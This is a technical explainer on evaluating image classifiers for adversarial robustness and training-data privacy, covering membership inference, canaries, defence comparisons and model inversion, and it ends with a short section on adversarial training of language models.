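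The ImageNet photographs in that last experiment had no protection, so the ε covers only the CIFAR-10 images. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) therefore sort results by the public data that the developer used. They also ask whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2, but give no rule for weighing accuracy against ε. Their public leaderboard instead compares accuracy at fixed ε values of 1, 3, 5 and 8. Entries must name the privacy accountant, and they stay unverified until someone reproduces the result and checks the privacy proof, because mistakes in such proofs are common.

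Even results with the same ε may not be comparable. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* reports 82.96% accuracy for its method at ε = 1, more than 26 points above DP-SGD, but acknowledges that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) states that a single pair of ε and δ describes DP-SGD's protection poorly. The full guarantee is a curve with a different δ for every ε, and the paper proposes a more accurate way to summarize it.

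### Why robustness needs one number and privacy needs two

An attacker who perturbs images succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong answer. Each success takes one image away from the classifier's correct answers, so the harm and the lost accuracy are the same quantity. (This treats all errors as equally harmful, which a bank or a hospital might dispute.)

Membership inference doesn't change the classifier's answers, so an attacker could identify every record in the training data without lowering accuracy. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure privacy. Aerni and colleagues tested two networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.60% and 88.29%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, attacks on highly exposed training records had a true-positive rate of 74.1% for the first network and 2.7% for the second.

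Privacy can't stand in for accuracy either. On a test set with ten classes of equal size, a classifier that answers "cat" for every image has a robust accuracy of 10%, because it gets the cats right under any perturbation and everything else wrong. That score shows the classifier is no better than guessing.

A classifier that always answers "cat" reveals nothing about its training data, provided that the developer chose "cat" without looking at that data. Training produces the same classifier with or without any given record, so differential privacy holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0, and no membership attack can do better than chance. A ranking by privacy alone would put this useless classifier first.

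Robust accuracy counts only answers that stay correct under attack, so it doesn't reward a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, merely for being stable. If robustness researchers reported only how often an attacker can change a classifier's answer, the constant classifier would get a perfect score, as it does on leakage, and they would need a second number for accuracy. A robust accuracy of 70% guarantees a clean accuracy of at least 70%, but a model with low leakage can still have low accuracy.

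The argument also applies to other attacks that extract data. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that reconstruct training data, such as a person's face, from a trained model. It says a defender should make the reconstructions worse while preserving the model's accuracy, and describes this as a trade-off because a defender can't always maximise both privacy and accuracy.

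Researchers can still rank defences by fixing one of the two quantities. On the leaderboard of Mokhtari and colleagues, the constant classifier would score 10% at every ε and come last. But a developer would still have to decide which ε to accept, and the ranking may differ at another value.

### Two terms with two meanings

Both fields use the letter ε and talk about minimum utility, but they mean different things.

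| | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What ε limits | How far an attacker may change an input | How much one record may change the probability of any training outcome |
| Who sets ε | The evaluator, as a condition of the test | The developer, mainly through the amount of noise |
| Effect of a larger ε | A harder test | A weaker guarantee |
| Minimum utility | The lowest accuracy an attacker can force | The lowest accuracy an evaluator will accept |

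At the same accuracy, a larger ε is a better result for robustness but a worse one for privacy.

The two kinds of minimum utility are also easy to confuse, because both are percentages of correct answers. The best network on RobustBench has a measured minimum of 73.71%, which a stronger attack could lower. Aerni and colleagues instead set their minimum before measuring privacy, requiring at least 88% accuracy from every defence in their main comparison, so it doesn't depend on the strength of the membership attack.

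### How averages hide the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues asked whether defences without a proof of privacy protect people as well as their developers had reported. They first objected to the usual measure, the attack's true-positive rate over a whole dataset, because it can look good even when some people have no privacy at all.

To illustrate this, they describe a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. It fully exposes that record and protects all the others. If D is the set of records in the evaluation, every attack on this defence satisfies

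$$\text{TPR} \;\le\; \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.102%, almost the same as for random guessing. Adding more records to the evaluation improves the score further, but the true-positive rate for the person whose record the defence exposes is still 100%, with no false positives.

Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, to measure LiRA's success on each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or an airplane without wings.

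Training 20,000 networks for every defence would take far too much computation. Aerni and colleagues instead used 500 records, called canaries, designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. They trained 64 networks per defence and put each canary in the training data of half of them. Each network served once as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. One guess per canary for each network gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false positives.

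Images with random wrong labels worked well as canaries for undefended networks, since the attack succeeded on them about as often as on the most exposed real image. Using the 500 most exposed real images gave a true-positive rate of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

### Five defences under adaptive attacks

The table lists the five defences, with the canaries that Aerni and colleagues chose for each.

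| Defence | How it should protect privacy | Canaries |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains the network to be less confident, then replaces its confidence values with random ones in the same order | Mislabelled images |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images |
| SELENA | Trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on each image using only answers from networks that never saw it | Mislabelled images with a duplicate |
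| Data-free distillation | Trains the final network only on synthetic images, labelled by a network that saw the real ones | Mislabelled images |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns to describe images without using labels, then adds a simple classifier | ImageNet photographs |

Testing two of the defences also required a different attack. LiRA uses confidence values, which HAMP replaces with random ones. But HAMP doesn't change the predicted label, so Aerni and colleagues ran the network on 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image and recorded which ones it labelled correctly. A simple classifier, trained on the shadow models' outputs, used this pattern to guess whether the image was a member of the training set. Over the whole dataset, this attack found nearly three times as many members as LiRA.

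In self-supervised learning, a network learns most about an image before it uses any labels. In that stage, it learns to describe two altered copies of the same image in similar ways. The adapted attack measures how similar the two descriptions are, since they should be most alike for images from the training data. The strongest version needs direct access to the part of the network that produces the descriptions.

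SELENA came with a proof that its ensemble of networks leaks nothing about an image if the attacker asks only about that image. The proof doesn't cover training data that also contains a near-copy of the image. Suppose a picture of a bird is mislabelled "airplane" and the data also contains an almost identical picture. Networks that weren't trained on the second picture may still have learned "airplane" from the first, and they carry that error into the label they give the second picture for training the final network. SELENA's developers had thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

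The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy and the attacks' true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The "whole dataset" column covers standard LiRA on ordinary images, and the last column covers the adapted attacks on canaries. Self-supervised learning appears twice because Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

| Defence | Accuracy | Whole dataset | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
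| HAMP | 88.00% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.60% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.88% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.84% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.11% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.41% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.29% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.12% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.79% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
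| None | 94.10% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free distillation looks like the best of the five defences when measured over the whole dataset, but it has the second-highest leakage on canaries. It trains the final network on synthetic images that don't look like the private ones, and some earlier work had treated this difference as evidence of privacy.

### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

DP-SGD did far better than its reputation for low accuracy suggested. None of the original evaluations of the five defences had compared them with a version of DP-SGD above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and much less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 times the clipping length in the medium-accuracy version and 0.00625 times in the high-accuracy one.

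With so little noise, the proof gives no meaningful guarantee. Even an ε of 8 allows an almost perfect attack, and ε is about 3,558 for the medium-accuracy version and about 180 million for the high-accuracy one. In practice, though, both versions leaked much less than the five defences. Nobody has fully explained why. Clipping probably helps, because it limits how far a strange or mislabelled image can pull the weights in one step.

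A trade-off curve makes these comparisons easier. One defence clearly beats another if it is both more accurate and less leaky. By this standard, high-accuracy DP-SGD beats HAMP, RelaxLoss and both versions of self-supervised learning. It doesn't beat SELENA, which is almost two points more accurate but leaks over five times as much. SELENA beats data-free distillation and the very-high-accuracy version of DP-SGD.

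The curve also shows that a small gain in accuracy can come with a large loss of privacy. Raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.12% to 91.79% increased leakage on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Aerni and colleagues cite a proof that, when data contains many rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to get the best possible accuracy. It is still not known whether every highly accurate CIFAR-10 network must expose someone's data.

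DP-SGD's lead depends on which attacks were tried, just as adversarial training's does. An attack gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks. Aerni and colleagues used adapted attacks against HAMP and self-supervised learning, but they knew of no adapted attack on a finished DP-SGD network that works better than LiRA. If someone finds one, the formal guarantee, with an ε of 180 million, will offer no protection. The comparison also covers only one dataset, and for the defended networks nobody has checked the canaries against the most exposed real image.

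*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (2024), by Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, reports similar results for distributed training, where participants share gradients instead of data and an attacker tries to learn private facts from them. They tested five defences against attackers who knew which defence was in use and attackers who didn't. Most of the defences without a proven privacy guarantee worked only against attackers who didn't know. DP-SGD worked against both, but fully preventing the attacks often took so much noise that the model was no longer useful. Low-noise DP-SGD may therefore be less effective against attackers who see every gradient than against those who see only the trained network.

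### The worst perturbation and the worst-off person

Robust accuracy takes the worst perturbation for each image but then averages over the images. Aerni and colleagues' measure takes the worst case over people, or rather over their records:

$$\text{leakage} = \max_{x}\;\text{TPR}_x \text{ at a low FPR}$$

Taking the worst case over images would make robust accuracy useless, because every classifier that gets even one test image wrong would score zero. For privacy, the worst case separates good defences from bad ones, with canary results in the table ranging from 2.7% to 100%.

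The difference is also moral, because someone who contributes a medical record has a claim to privacy that doesn't depend on how well the model protects everyone else. As Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning."

Knolle and colleagues measured individual risk in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and hospital records. For each dataset, they trained 200 networks on random groups of patients and calculated how well an attack could tell which networks had trained on a given record. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a network trained on the record is more confident about it than a network that wasn't. A value of 0.5 means the attack is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. Many patients had several records, so the researchers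 set each patient's risk to that of their most exposed record.

In every dataset, the attack was nearly perfect for a small group of patients, while the usual figure for the whole dataset was close to what guessing would give. On a set of skin photographs, larger networks made better diagnoses but exposed more patients. The share of patients for whom the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest network to about one in ten with the largest.

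The risk was also higher for some groups than for others. In a set of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid (the US public insurance for people on low incomes) appeared among the most exposed 1% of records more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared there 31% more often.

Training with differential privacy lowered the risk for individual patients, but at ε = 1 some patients were more exposed than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee covered one record at a time, and these patients had contributed several. Covering everything a patient contributed would require privacy accounting per patient instead of per record.

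### What each field could borrow

A robust accuracy of 73.71% doesn't show whether the failures are spread evenly across classes or concentrated in one. If most of a road-sign classifier's failures involved stop signs, the average wouldn't reveal that danger. Evaluators could also publish robust accuracy for the worst class without running any more attacks.

Privacy researchers already use adaptive attacks, but a fixed bundle like AutoAttack would be harder to copy. Unlike an attacker who perturbs images, a membership attacker can't try several attacks and see which one works. Suppose ten attacks each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker calls a record a member whenever any of them does. This finds more members, but the combined false-positive rate could be as high as 1%, so an evaluator would have to set a new threshold for the whole bundle.

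### What evaluators have adopted since

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is now a standard measure, and *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely adopted. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to synthetic data, recommends it along with canaries and gives a false-positive rate of 1% as an example.

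Fewer evaluators seem to have adopted the rest of Aerni and colleagues' method. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses the same training methods, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 networks, and extends the tests to two more datasets. But Zhang and Tramèr also worked on the 2024 study, so the paper isn't independent evidence that the method has spread.

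Their own attack uses no shadow models, because training them takes too much compute when the target network is very large. Instead, it compares the target network's confidence on an image with its confidence on similar images that the network didn't train on. If the network is much more confident about the original, it probably trained on it. The similar images can't be too close to the original, because a network that has memorised a photograph will also be unusually confident about near-copies. This attack works much better than an earlier one that also used a single network, though it doesn't fully match attacks with shadow models.

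Jälkö and colleagues found that common tests can also exaggerate leakage. Evaluators usually draw the training sets for all their networks from one fixed pool of records. The sets overlap, so the networks' scores vary less than they would with fresh data, which makes members easier to tell apart from non-members. If each set contains half of the pool, the variance can be about half of what it should be. A record with a true AUC of 0.84 would then appear to have an AUC of 0.92. Jälkö and colleagues propose a correction that needs no extra training.

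Aerni and colleagues trained networks for each defence that shared 49,500 of roughly 49,750 training images. Whether this concern applies even more to their networks depends on the threat model. Differential privacy protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the others, so keeping the other records fixed is right for that attacker. An attacker who knows less would probably do worse.

Many evaluators pool the scores of all records and choose one threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% on average, but the rate for individual records can be much higher or lower. Jälkö and colleagues found that using a single threshold exaggerated the average leakage in their tests and could change which defence looked more private. Rescaling each record's scores before pooling them largely solved the problem.

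Measuring the risk to each person still takes a lot of computation. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes an estimate that takes less, but says that finding the privacy guarantee for an individual record is an open challenge. It also warns that developers can't solve the problem by deleting the most exposed records, since this often exposes others that were safe before. In an announcement by the Technical University of Munich (2026), Knolle and colleagues call for developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model.

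## What robust accuracy leaves out: accuracy without an attack, and privacy

Ranking networks by robust accuracy alone can put the less useful one first. Suppose network A has 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, while network B has 80% and 62%. That ranking would put B first, although B makes four times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

Which network gives more correct answers depends on how often someone attacks. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs and always finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, the percentages of correct answers are

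$$A = 95 - 35q \qquad\qquad B = 80 - 18q$$

With attacks on 10% of inputs, A gets 91.5% right and B gets 78.2%. B overtakes A only when 17q is more than 15, which requires attacks on more than about 88% of inputs, a rate hardly any classifier faces.

B looks better if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, as they might in a malware detector. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, B is the better choice once attacks make up 43% of inputs. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 7%.

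The same arithmetic can help a developer decide whether to use adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the undefended network at the bottom of the table has 94.78% and 0%. The robust network classifies more inputs correctly once attackers perturb more than about 1.5% of them. But the best ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a clean accuracy of about 99.5%. If one of those also fell to 0% under attack, the threshold would be about 7.3%. The clean accuracy a developer gives up for robustness therefore depends on which ordinary network they would otherwise have used.

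### The gap to ordinary networks

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* measured this loss of clean accuracy for 186 networks from four RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts an ordinary network's clean accuracy from the robust network's, using several choices of ordinary network. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. The second-to-last column uses ordinary networks with the same or a related architecture, and the last column includes only those with the same architecture.

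| Leaderboard | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best | Gap to the median | Gap to a matched network | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

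The choice of reference matters most on ImageNet, where the accuracy gap to the best ordinary network is almost twice the gap to the median one. The best ordinary networks often have newer designs and more training data, so the gap to them overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. *VanillaBench* also calculates the gaps without the ordinary networks that used extra data, but the best score stays the same on every dataset, so this filter does little to separate the effect of extra data from that of adversarial training.

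Matching the architecture is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, all of them on the CIFAR leaderboards. For example, many of the most robust networks are WideResNet-70-16s, and there is no published accuracy for an ordinary one. The stand-in is a much smaller network with 95.34% accuracy, although another small network from the same family reaches 96.0%. A less accurate stand-in makes the loss of accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. On the ℓ2 leaderboard, one robust network looks 0.40 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but every network there with an exact match is at least 0.84 points less accurate than its counterpart.

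The averages also include old and unusual networks, such as the five-layer certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy. The ten most robust networks on each ℓ∞ leaderboard come closer to the best ordinary network, with average gaps of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. (Some captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 network below 64% clean accuracy, which can't be right if the average is 87.49%.)

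The best way to measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) is to train the same network twice, once with adversarial training and once without. When Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. *VanillaBench* proposes training ordinary versions of today's largest robust networks, which would show how much clean accuracy those networks lose in becoming robust.

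### Why some of the cost may be unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d other values is almost useless by itself, because it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only ηy, where η is small.

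With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak value has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on this average.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak value by 0.06 towards the wrong label. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is right 0.13% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

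A cleverer combination of the values doesn't help. In 5% of clean examples, x₁ is wrong and the weak values point to the right answer. In the other 95%, x₁ is right, but the attacker can reverse the weak values. The two kinds of input then look the same and have opposite correct answers, so the classifier has to side with either x₁ or the weak values. For every clean example it loses by siding with x₁, it gains up to 19 under attack, because 95/5 = 19. In general, if x₁ is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of e satisfies

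$$\mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, since they apply even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of all the probabilities.

It is less clear that photographs work this way. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits, where ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label and adversarial training gave them none. They also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images and lowers it only when there are more.

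### Ways to reduce the cost

Synthetic training images later raised clean and robust accuracy together, so early robust networks were far from the theoretical limit, whatever it is. Much of the apparent trade-off came from a shortage of data. This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who cite earlier work suggesting that robust training needs more data than ordinary training, but it means their bound probably explains only part of the gap.

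*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the usual image collections allow both accuracy and robustness. Images from different classes differ by more than twice the perturbation budget, so no perturbed image can be within the budget of two images with different labels. A classifier could therefore label every original and perturbed image in these collections correctly, and the paper attributes the failure to find one to current training methods. But it may not be possible to learn such a classifier from a limited number of images, and it may not work on new ones.

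Another reply is that the usual definition of robustness is wrong. Robust accuracy requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer changes. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes instead that the classifier's probabilities for each perturbed image should match the true probabilities for that image. This makes sense for the photographs of horses that people saw as dogs after an attack. It would also remove most of the conflict in the example with weak values, because a perturbed input there looks like a typical input with the other label. But the attacker would still have changed the classifier's answer, and anyone who needed the original label would get the wrong one.

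Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, accept the trade-off and combine two networks, one robust and one accurate. The mixture weights the robust network's probabilities by α and the accurate network's by 1 − α, treating the accurate network's chosen class as having probability 1. When the networks disagree, the mixture chooses the robust network's class if the gap between that network's two highest probabilities is more than (1 − α)/α.

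With α = 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.67. If the robust network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.05, the mixture answers "dog" whatever the accurate network chose. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the mixture answers "cat" if the accurate network chose it. An attacker can easily fool the accurate network, but also has to lower the robust one's confidence.

The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they classify an image correctly, even under attack, than when they misclassify a clean one. Bai and colleagues increase this difference with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, so neither network needs more training. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

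| Dataset | Robust network | Accurate network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27%, 71.07% | 98.50%, 0% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22%, 42.67% | 91.38%, 0% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92%, 59.56% | 86.18%, 0% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

The mixing formula blocks some gradients, so Bai and colleagues used an adaptive version of AutoAttack that works around this. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, then found no additional adversarial examples. This is a good sign that the workaround succeeded.

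The CIFAR-100 mixture ranks below its robust network on a leaderboard, but it classifies more inputs correctly unless attackers perturb at least 90% of them. For the CIFAR-10 mixture, the threshold is 59%. Better training has since allowed a single network, the largest transformer of Wu and colleagues, to exceed the CIFAR-10 mixture's accuracy both with and without an attack.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

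Adversarial training can make a network reveal more about its training data. Robustness leaderboards don't list how much a network reveals, though they do list its clean accuracy.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, used membership inference to compare ordinary networks with networks trained by six defences, three of which were forms of adversarial training and three of which came with proofs of robustness. They used the simple confidence-threshold attack and a version that perturbs the image before checking the confidence. Training and test images counted equally, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

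On CIFAR-10, the better version of the attack correctly guessed whether an image was in the training set 57.43% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.67% for one trained with PGD. Adversarial training makes a network fit a whole region around each training image, and this fit carries over poorly to new images. When attacked with PGD, the PGD-trained network classified 96.08% of its training images correctly but only 46.61% of the test images. An attacker could perturb every image and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classified it correctly. This crude rule would be right about 75% of the time.

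Song and colleagues also varied the training budget. In the table, the PGD columns use the same budget as the training did.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Training images correct under PGD | Test images correct under PGD | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.01% | – | – | 57.43% |
| 2/255 | 93.74% | 99.99% | 82.20% | 66.54% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 99.89% | 70.03% | 72.43% |
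| 8/255 | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |

A larger perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy and increased privacy leakage. Another experiment perturbed only some of the training images. The privacy attack was right 67.20% of the time when half of the images were perturbed and 72.22% when three-quarters were. Because these experiments changed only the training, they are good evidence that adversarial training caused the extra leakage in these networks.

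However, equally robust networks can leak different amounts. A network trained with a version of the TRADES loss had almost the same accuracy under PGD, 46.50%, but the privacy attack on it was right only 67.08% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, Song and colleagues added a penalty for differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, and the privacy attack's success rate fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, below the 57.12% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy fell by about four points. On face photographs, the same penalty reduced the leakage but left it above the ordinary network's.

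The large difference between training and test images looks like robust overfitting. Early stopping and synthetic images reduce it, so today's best networks may well leak less about their training images than these did. Synthetic images could add a privacy risk, though, because the generator was also trained on the original photographs.

Song and colleagues reported only the attack's average accuracy, which doesn't show how exposed the most vulnerable records are.

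### Model inversion

A model inversion attacker tries to reconstruct a face recognition network's training data by using an image generator to search for a face that the network labels as a chosen person with high confidence. Researchers usually count the attack as a success if a second classifier also labels the face as that person.

Two studies from 2026 found that defences against model inversion tend to make networks less robust. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested three defences meant to limit how much a network depends on its private training images. The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. All of these networks had zero robust accuracy with a budget of about 8/255, so the last column uses 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step.

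| Defence | Clean accuracy | Successful reconstructions | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

Across 18 networks, a formula using clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three small budgets predicted the reconstruction rate with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is only a correlation, and a formula with four inputs can fit 18 networks fairly easily. There were also exceptions, such as a ResNet-152 with the MID defence on CelebA, another collection of faces. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 was 13.9%, compared with 5.0% for the undefended network.

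Torp and colleagues then tested for a cause. They trained ten networks and added an extra loss term to a randomly chosen half. The term does the opposite of adversarial training. The training program perturbs a photograph of one person until the network labels it as someone else, then trains the network to give that wrong label. This rewards the network for using features that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. With the extra term, the reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%.

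Because the choice of networks was random, the extra term almost certainly caused the drop. It is less certain that the term worked through the features the network learned, since it might also have made the attacker's search harder. The experiment also tested only one direction, so it doesn't show that making a network more robust makes its training data easier to reconstruct.

In October, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tried stronger attacks with a different loss and a learning rate ten times as high. On FaceScrub, the reconstruction rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS and from 82.3% to 96.9% for an undefended network. It stayed at 5.8% for a network trained with the reversed loss term, so the term is less likely to have merely obstructed the search.

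The July formula didn't work for defences that interfere with the attacker's gradients. Smith and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the original three defences and undefended networks, then used it to predict the reconstruction rates for eight other training methods. The pseudo-R² for these methods was 0.60 with the standard attack and classifier, and 0.74 with the stronger attacks and a different scoring classifier. Although the wider relationship is still a correlation, some of the apparent exceptions therefore arose because the attack failed, as happened with defences against adversarial examples that looked strong until they were attacked properly.

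Whether adversarial training itself makes faces easier to reconstruct depends on how researchers score the reconstructions. With the standard scoring classifier, the attack succeeded on 67.6% of attempts against an adversarially trained network and 82.3% against an undefended one. When Smith and colleagues rescored the same images with an adversarially trained classifier, the order reversed, with success rates of 93.4% against the adversarially trained network and 46.3% against the undefended one. They treat neither classifier's scores as the correct ones. The same three researchers carried out both studies, so an independent test with human judges would be valuable.

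A network can also resist model inversion and still be very vulnerable to membership inference. Torp and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. It classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 0.1% of the test images, so an attacker could identify its training images almost perfectly. But faces reconstructed from this network were much further from the real ones than faces reconstructed from an ordinary network.

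### Which figures to report

A complete report on a robust classifier should give both its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, with the norm, budget and attack used to measure the latter, so that readers can work out which network is better at the rate of attack they expect. It should also give the clean accuracy of the same network after ordinary training on the same data, to show how much adversarial training lowered it, and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network available for the task.

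Privacy figures are necessary only when the training data is private. A developer who trains on medical records should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate for the most exposed records, measured with attacks that also perturb the inputs. For a face recognition network, the report should add the success rate of model inversion, measured with an attack adapted to that network and scored by more than one classifier. Combining the accuracy and privacy figures into one score would require deciding how many wrong answers are as bad as exposing one person's data, which depends on what the classifier is for.

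## Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only add, remove or swap whole tokens, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can make small numerical changes, such as raising a pixel value from 100 to 103. The language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient nearly always leads to numbers that don't belong to any token, so PGD can't produce an altered text this way.

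An attacker who changes text has to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens to a text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the inner maximum in adversarial training "a hard combinatorial problem" for this reason. Gradients can suggest promising token swaps, but the attacker has to test them on the model, so the search is slow and misses many attacks that would work.

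Tests on text are less reliable than tests on images. PGD reduces the accuracy of an undefended image classifier to almost zero. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automatic attacks typically failed on some requests even against undefended chatbots, and that people writing prompts by hand did better.

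There is also no agreed measure of a small change to text. Deleting "not" changes three letters and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change most of the letters and keep the meaning. *perturber* (2026) describes a program that alters questions without changing their meaning. Its character-level changes had a median edit distance of 0.13, where 0 means identical text, and its rewrites reached 0.52. A language model judged both kinds to be equivalent to the original questions.

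Researchers therefore usually limit the kind of change instead of its size. They might let the attacker add ten tokens to the end of a text, or reword a request in any way that keeps its meaning. For attacks on chatbots they often set no limit, since a harmful answer does the same damage however strange the question was.

### Altered text and altered representations

*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) divides adversarial training for text into discrete and continuous methods. Discrete methods search for altered texts that make the model fail, then train the model on them with the right answers. The model therefore trains on the kind of input it will receive in use, but finding these texts takes a lot of computation. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one discrete method at $192 for a model with seven billion weights.

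Continuous training perturbs the embeddings instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

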